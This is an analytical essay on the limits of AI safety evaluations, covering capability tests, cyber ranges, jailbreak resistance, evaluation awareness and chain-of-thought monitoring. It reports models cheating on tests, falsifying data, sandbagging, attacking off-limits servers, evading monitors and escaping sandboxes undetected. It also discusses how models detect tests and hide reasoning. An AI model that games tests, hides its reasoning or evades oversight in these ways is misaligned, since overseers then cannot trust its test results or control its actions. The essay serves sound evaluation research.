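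Finally, nothing important can change after the test, and better scaffolding can make an old result obsolete even if the model stays the same.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that more thorough testing of the same kind won't fix this. Logically they are right, but in practice some failures are far more informative than others. A model that completes two of 32 steps, and gets no further with ten times the budget, is probably a long way from being able to take over a network. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that makes a failure informative by checking whether the score has stopped rising. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. But a score that has levelled off may rise again if the model is given different tools.

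The argument from failure is also better suited to human misuse than to a model acting against its developer's wishes. To assess misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that a person could elicit, but a model acting against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Successes can also mislead if the model succeeds at something other than the intended task. This happened in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

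METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. As Transformer describes the test, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A standard curve for this is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person would need for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β (beta) sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only three.

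A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 working hours. The model itself may finish such a task in 20 minutes or take two days. eWeek (2026) also warns that the figure is not a universal measure of performance, because different tests measure different abilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic scaffold.

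METR then had to decide how to score these runs. Imagine that a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if METR throws out the runs with cheating. If the model cheats in all ten runs, the rate is 0%, 100% or unknown. Long tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%, so the scoring choice can change the result a lot.

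| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces an estimate of nearly seven working weeks. Because the tasks take a day at most, that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

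Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is a fair compromise only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are mostly ones that were going well. In Sol's case, discarding the runs with cheating also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

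METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the rate of cheating depended partly on the test, since METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect it. For comparison, METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval was already wide, but readers could still learn from it roughly what kind of task the model could handle.

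METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement was sensible, and METR was open about how it had reached it. But an official who relied on it would have been relying largely on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that progress had stayed on trend.

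Other testers have the same problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A time horizon also depends on the budget for each task. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14. A note from METR (2026) reasonably suggests that a raw score is fine if a larger budget hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take the budget into account.

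### Eight months of cyber ranges

A finding of inability can be correct and still be out of date within weeks. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It couldn't finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this failure was weak evidence about the ability to attack industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range.

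By May that failure was out of date, because Anthropic had given AISI a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI pointed out in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that large jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. A rule that required fresh tests only for new models could have missed this jump.

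The same publication shows how quickly the best models were improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that their time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even the new trend. Suppose a developer shows that today's best models have a quarter of the time horizon needed for some attack. At 4.7 months per doubling, that gap would close in a little over nine months. AISI stresses that its curve is not a forecast, but a regulator who ignored it would have underestimated how fast models would improve, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

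AISI then built a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with strong security controls and no planted way in. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate route to victory. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

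AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had struggled to measure in June, never solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

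Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result rules out the argument that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe because it lacks the skill to compromise a hardened network, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-guarded company. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold.

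The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Sol had done slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, where it scored 14%. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about using human ideas of difficulty to predict which challenges a model will solve next.

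### What harder tests cost

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. By May 2026, AISI's set of smaller cyber tasks had nearly reached that point. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI kept a tight limit on the tokens models could use, partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

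A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not how much further the ability extends or whether the next model is more dangerous. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone had run a model. The test would also lose much of its value once the flaws became public, and leaving them unfixed to preserve the test would put users at risk. One AI company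 told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

That would also add to the burden of containment. A test hard enough to be informative may require a model that is dangerous to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

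Biological weapons pose a further problem for testers, because the harm depends on what people can do with their hands. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which some people get the model's help and others don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together stood in for a more hazardous procedure. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

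The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About 5% of the AI group (four people) did so, compared with about 7% of the internet group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including one where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

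So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, the researchers would have needed about 640 people, four times as many as they had. The study was already unusually large for the field and involved months of laboratory work.

The effort was still worthwhile, because cheaper tests can give a different impression. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who had only the internet. The studies used different tasks and participants, so their results don't contradict each other. But an official who had read only about the written plans would probably have expected a clearer benefit at the laboratory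 bench, where a person with good instructions can still contaminate the sample.

The more realistic study also took longer. By the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, developers had released newer models than the ones in the trial. Their result is good evidence about what mid-2025 models did for novices over one summer, but it is weak evidence about a model released in December 2026 and no evidence about what such a model could do for a trained biologist.

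### How long safeguards hold

OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical threshold, so it relied on safeguards, as several companies had done over the risk of biological weapons in 2025. It also expanded its testing of those safeguards and of its security controls.

Testing can disprove a claim that no attacker can get past the safeguards, but it cannot confirm one, because the next attack might work however many have failed. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their chance would be higher.

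Skilled testers usually find flaws in a system's safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and had found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore the more useful measurement. Testing laboratories have long rated safes by how many minutes they withstand experts with specified tools, and manufacturers don't claim that a safe is impossible to open. AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, for certain kinds of malicious request. The time rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart.

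This is real progress, and it will stop many casual attackers. But it doesn't establish a general trend, because it compares only two models, and AISI found that protection varied between models and between types of request. A determined group can also easily put in several hours of expert work, and it has to do so only once. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or share it until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The figure for expert hours therefore needs to come with an estimate of how quickly the developer detects and stops an attack.

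Automation may further reduce the effort needed to jailbreak a system. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour are a less reliable measure of difficulty when an attack runs by itself, so evaluators would also need to report how much computing it took.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repair safeguards and close accounts. It can't do so after publishing the weights, because users can then retrain the model. In October 2026, AISI tested removing hazardous material from the training data of biological models as a possible remedy. It found that the method was effective, but that later retraining could undo some of the protection.

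This matters for closed models too, because open ones are not far behind. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep its level of cyber ability from attackers for less than a year.

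## When the system can tell it is being tested

Suppose the bank's email agent notices that all the customers in the test database opened their accounts on the same day. It could reasonably infer that the emails are a test. If it then guards these customers' details more carefully than it would guard a real customer's, its clean test record is poor evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It does no harm by itself, because a model can recognise a test and carry on as usual. *Sandbagging* is deliberately underperforming in a test, for example to hide a skill that the developer would want to restrict. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would help it reach a long-term goal.

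Overfitting and cheating, two more familiar faults, also distort scores. A model *overfits* to a benchmark when its training included the questions or close copies of them. It then scores better on that benchmark than on similar tasks, whether or not it recognises the test. Evaluators can expose overfitting by writing fresh questions, but these don't help with evaluation awareness if they still look like test questions. A model may also cheat to raise its score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's coding tasks. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of sandbagging.

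### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

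Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose. An inspector with the source code could have found it, and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. A language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that by the end of a training stage meant to improve a model's abilities, the model sometimes reasoned at length about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in a test, in training or neither.

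A developer also can't delete the ability to recognize tests the way Volkswagen could delete its test-detection code. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) traces this ability to a general skill at reasoning about one's circumstances, which models learn because it helps them reach goals. A bank's agent that can spot a fake customer in a test can probably also spot a fake invoice, which the bank wants it to do.

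The comparison is too harsh in one respect. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and changed what the car did, whereas a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

### How recognition weakens a clean record

The case for distrusting good behaviour in tests rests on three premises: models can tell tests from real use, some of them behave differently when they can tell, and evaluators can't always detect that they can tell. A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence from tests.

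Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well in a test that it recognises. It then fails a share (1 − r)m of its tests, and its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is

(1 − (1 − r)m)ⁿ.

If m is 5% and n is 100, a model that recognises no tests has a 0.6% chance of a clean record, and one that recognises nine in ten has a 61% chance. A safe model would pass every time, so 100 clean tests are strong evidence of safety if r is zero but very weak evidence if r is 90%. The rule of three now puts a limit of 3/n on (1 − r)m, so the limit on m itself is 3/((1 − r)n), which is ten times higher when r is 90% than when r is zero. When r is 100%, a clean record sets no limit on m.

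The assumption that a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises is a worst case. In practice, evaluators know neither r nor how much a given model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five closed questions about every transcript. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in this ability within a few months.

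These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, but nobody asks them during an ordinary test. Many of the test transcripts were also short question-and-answer exercises, which are probably easier to recognize as tests than realistic work is. The first premise is still well supported, and each generation of models strengthens it.

### Adding and removing the suspicion

The second premise needs an experiment, because a model might mention tests most often in scenarios where it would have behaved well anyway. Apollo Research and OpenAI ran one as part of a project, published in September 2025, on reducing covert actions such as withholding information that a task calls for. They edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes before it acts (its chain of thought). Apollo Research reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about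 a possible test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that the suspicion affected the behaviour. But the effect was limited. Even with the suspicion, o3 took covert actions often enough for anyone to notice, and its test results understated the rate by a factor of less than two.

Anthropic suppressed patterns in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview that corresponded to evaluation awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a check on this method in its literature review. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew in advance what behaviour the method should bring out. Adjusting the model's internal activity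 made it behave in a test as it did with real users.

A newer result suggests that the effect may be growing, though its author calls it very tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task with a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The share for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

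There is substantial evidence on the other side. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of what the test measured pushed performance in the opposite direction from a true one.

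So a model's guess about what the tester wants may matter more than whether it recognizes the test. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is, and evaluators have no standard way to correct for this.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators usually look for awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about tests. This worked well on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. The model also had low rates of deception. Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

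But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple detectors trained on the internal activity of six other models showed that all six represented test prompts differently from real ones.

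Anthropic has since reported a more demanding measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. It counts a transcript only if internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, 43% of transcripts met this standard, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse. An official who reads the figure knows that something distorts the audit, but not in which direction or by how much.

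### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

Concealment is easiest to study when someone already knows which models are hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest at AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm the hidden ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd, harmless habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

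The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three honest models. It therefore classified one of the five models correctly, compared with three if it had called every model honest.

In the next phase the blue team had 80 hours and permission to train the models. It classified only two of the five correctly, but it found that training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. The training also sometimes improved honest models, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

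That hardly matters for a capability test. A developer that wants to know whether a model can break into a network needs the model's best score, not a diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a short-term precaution. However, the training requires correct answers to the kind of task in the test, because training on other tasks didn't work. Testers may not have those answers if nobody has solved the problem. A model that underperforms to protect a goal of its own might also be harder to restore than one that responds to a password.

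The contest involved one blue team and one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, so it can't show how often evaluators would miss a model that was really sandbagging. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no reasoning to reveal the sandbagging. Today's models would probably reveal it more often.

### Two readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples. A version of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had done so in 43%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the drop.

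Sol may have been less aware that it was being tested, which would make its behaviour in Apollo's tests a better guide to its behaviour in use than GPT-5.5's had been. Or it may have been just as aware but shown it less. The tests would then be as distorted as before, and evaluators would have lost one way to detect this.

Some evidence suggests lower awareness of being tested. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, though a model can misjudge the purpose and still recognise that it is being tested. AISI found mentions of a test in only 3.2% of samples in one evaluation and 9% in another. But when OpenAI searched the chain of thought on a different set of tests, it found slightly more reasoning about grading and monitoring in Sol than in GPT-5.5. METR also saw plenty of reasoning about the test environment.

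There is also some evidence of lower openness. OpenAI measured how often Sol could follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, which is about three times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.4% but still very low. However, AISI found that Sol often described its own strategies as cheating in its reasoning while playing them down to the user. A model trying to conceal its thinking would have little reason to hide its suspicions about a test but write openly about its cheating.

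Deliberate concealment therefore looks unlikely, but a model can leave a thought unwritten without trying to hide it. Sol may well have recognised Apollo's tests about as often as GPT-5.5 and mentioned it less. Editing Sol's reasoning, as the researchers did with o3, or suppressing the internal signs of awareness would test this much better than counting its remarks.

### The cleaner successor

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly overtly, and that OpenAI caught this and told METR. It inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect worse behaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power or faking good behaviour. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use of the model and with not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

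This is reasonable up to a point. Catching a clumsy cheat shows that the monitors work on clumsy cheats, but a model that faked good behaviour would presumably take more care. METR warned that it might become *more* concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle this, since doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

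Such a model arrived about ten weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains these comparisons:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits server during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
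| Misbehaved seriously in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI has a good case that much of this improvement is real. It finished training Astra to respect limits before it wrote the test with warnings and barriers. Serious misbehaviour also halved in the replayed tasks, which resemble ordinary work much more than the planted traps do. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the fall was still about 57%.

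That last check removes only the awareness of testing that the models voiced. Astra voiced it in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, good or bad. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but the ability means that finding no sandbagging is weaker evidence that none occurred than it was for earlier models.

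AISI simulated difficult security challenges in which the internet appeared to be open by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. That would make the result less alarming, but AISI is right not to dismiss it, because a model that mistakes a real environment for a test can do real damage. In earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they broke their limits.

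### Making the test harder to spot

Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the tools and message patterns of a commercial coding agent and had another model play the user. On ordinary coding tasks, four models did little better than chance at telling the simulation from AISI's real usage, and the best was right 62% of the time.

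Realism helped much less once the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the models could still tell those scenarios from ordinary work. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better engineering can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, since few real users ask a model to retrain its own replacement. The second kind may also matter less, because if the same request would make the model suspicious in real use too, the test still predicts what it would do there.

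The other worry about realism is selection. Souly and colleagues let the simulator back up and try again when a model voiced suspicion. They acknowledge that this could select versions in which the model is still suspicious but doesn't show it, though they expect the effect to be small for now.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the artificial detail. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about grading when it replayed traffic with Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Replays are still the most natural tests available, but Astra's higher rate suggests that this advantage may shrink.

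Measuring test awareness inside the model can reveal awareness that the chain of thought leaves out, and suppressing it can show how it affects the model's behavior. Both require much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and the measurements have their own weaknesses. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) makes the more speculative proposal of removing information about specific tests and monitoring methods from training data, but acknowledges that the case for it rests heavily on intuition and needs experiments.

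Volkswagen was caught after researchers put measuring equipment in its cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for an AI system is monitoring after release. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use. It has also begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in use, which could show how far to trust the next set of test results. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has started, which is too late if nobody can reverse the harm.

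### Evidence that survives recognition

A model can't fake an ability it lacks if evaluators rule out cheating. Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, which shows that it could do so whether or not it recognised the exercise. A finding that a model can't do something is less reliable if the model recognises the test, because it may be underperforming on purpose. Training the model on correct answers can partly solve this problem.

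Bad behaviour in a test is worth investigating even if the model thought the situation was fake. The developer has learned what the model will do when it thinks so, and the model will sometimes mistake a real situation for a fake one. Good behaviour deserves more weight if it persists when researchers add, remove or suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Officials can learn much more from that comparison than from a count of how often the model mentioned a test.

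Some protections work regardless of what the model believes. For example, access controls can confine the bank's agent to the logged-in customer's account whether or not the agent thinks the customer is real.

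## Looking inside the model for evidence

Suppose two versions of the bank's agent both refuse to send a stranger somebody else's account details. One refuses because the stranger isn't the account holder, and the other because the email looks like a test. Their replies may match word for word, but the agent that suspected a test might send the details to a stranger whose email looks real. Someone who could see why each agent refused would know which one to trust.

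Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and every model produces internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Both can provide evidence about a model's reasons. Anyone can read a chain of thought, but it may leave out something that affected the answer. The internal activity includes everything the model computes, but researchers can interpret only part of it.

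### Reasoning written as text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, makes the case for using a model's written reasoning as evidence. It argues that the reasoning may reveal the model's plans, either because the model has to write in order to think or because it tends to write out its thinking anyway.

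The claim that a model must write out its longer reasoning is based on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result computed near the top can't return to the lower layers unless the model writes it down as a new token, which then enters at the bottom. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, would need that much reasoning. On easier tasks, monitoring depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, which training could remove.

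Models' reasoning has often been explicit about misbehaviour. The position paper quotes examples such as "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning and block the action. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

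For this to work, the reasoning has to be *legible*, meaning that people can follow it, and *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually drives the answer. Legibility is easier to measure because a judge needs only the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an AI model score legibility and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text.

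A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) pairs each with a test. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a clue to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions using it. The text may also give the model room to compute without describing the computation. Researchers can investigate this by altering the text and seeing whether the answer gets worse. Finally, a model could hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning would make the model perform worse even though the meaning stayed the same.

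Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the clue test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old, and they could answer the questions without much written reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about a long and difficult act of sabotage. But they do show that a model can omit the factor that decided its answer without being trained to hide it. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to think aloud.

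### Signs of decline in 2026

METR obtained details of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that, at the start of 2026, none of them could do long chains of reasoning without writing it out in a chain of thought. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic also played the part of a rogue model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. In March, OpenAI published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

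In September, GPT-6 Astra showed a large jump in what models can do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its 50% time horizon without such reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, gives a similar figure for mathematics. Without writing out its working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model managed only six-minute problems.

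A model probably needs far less thinking than forty minutes' worth of mathematics to conclude that an email is a test and that it should behave well. But it would still have to use the text to work out a plan that takes days.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. AISI found that recent models could more often leave out specified content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, but OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. These experiments mostly measure how well models can evade monitoring when asked, and there is much less evidence about how often they do so unprompted.

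The decline is uneven. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but still legible and no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning once reasoning length is taken into account. Anthropic's own audits found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Still, the overall decline is fairly clear. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

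If the reasoning becomes uninformative, a developer can still watch what the model does, but that is getting harder too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and even then the model often refused to try. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

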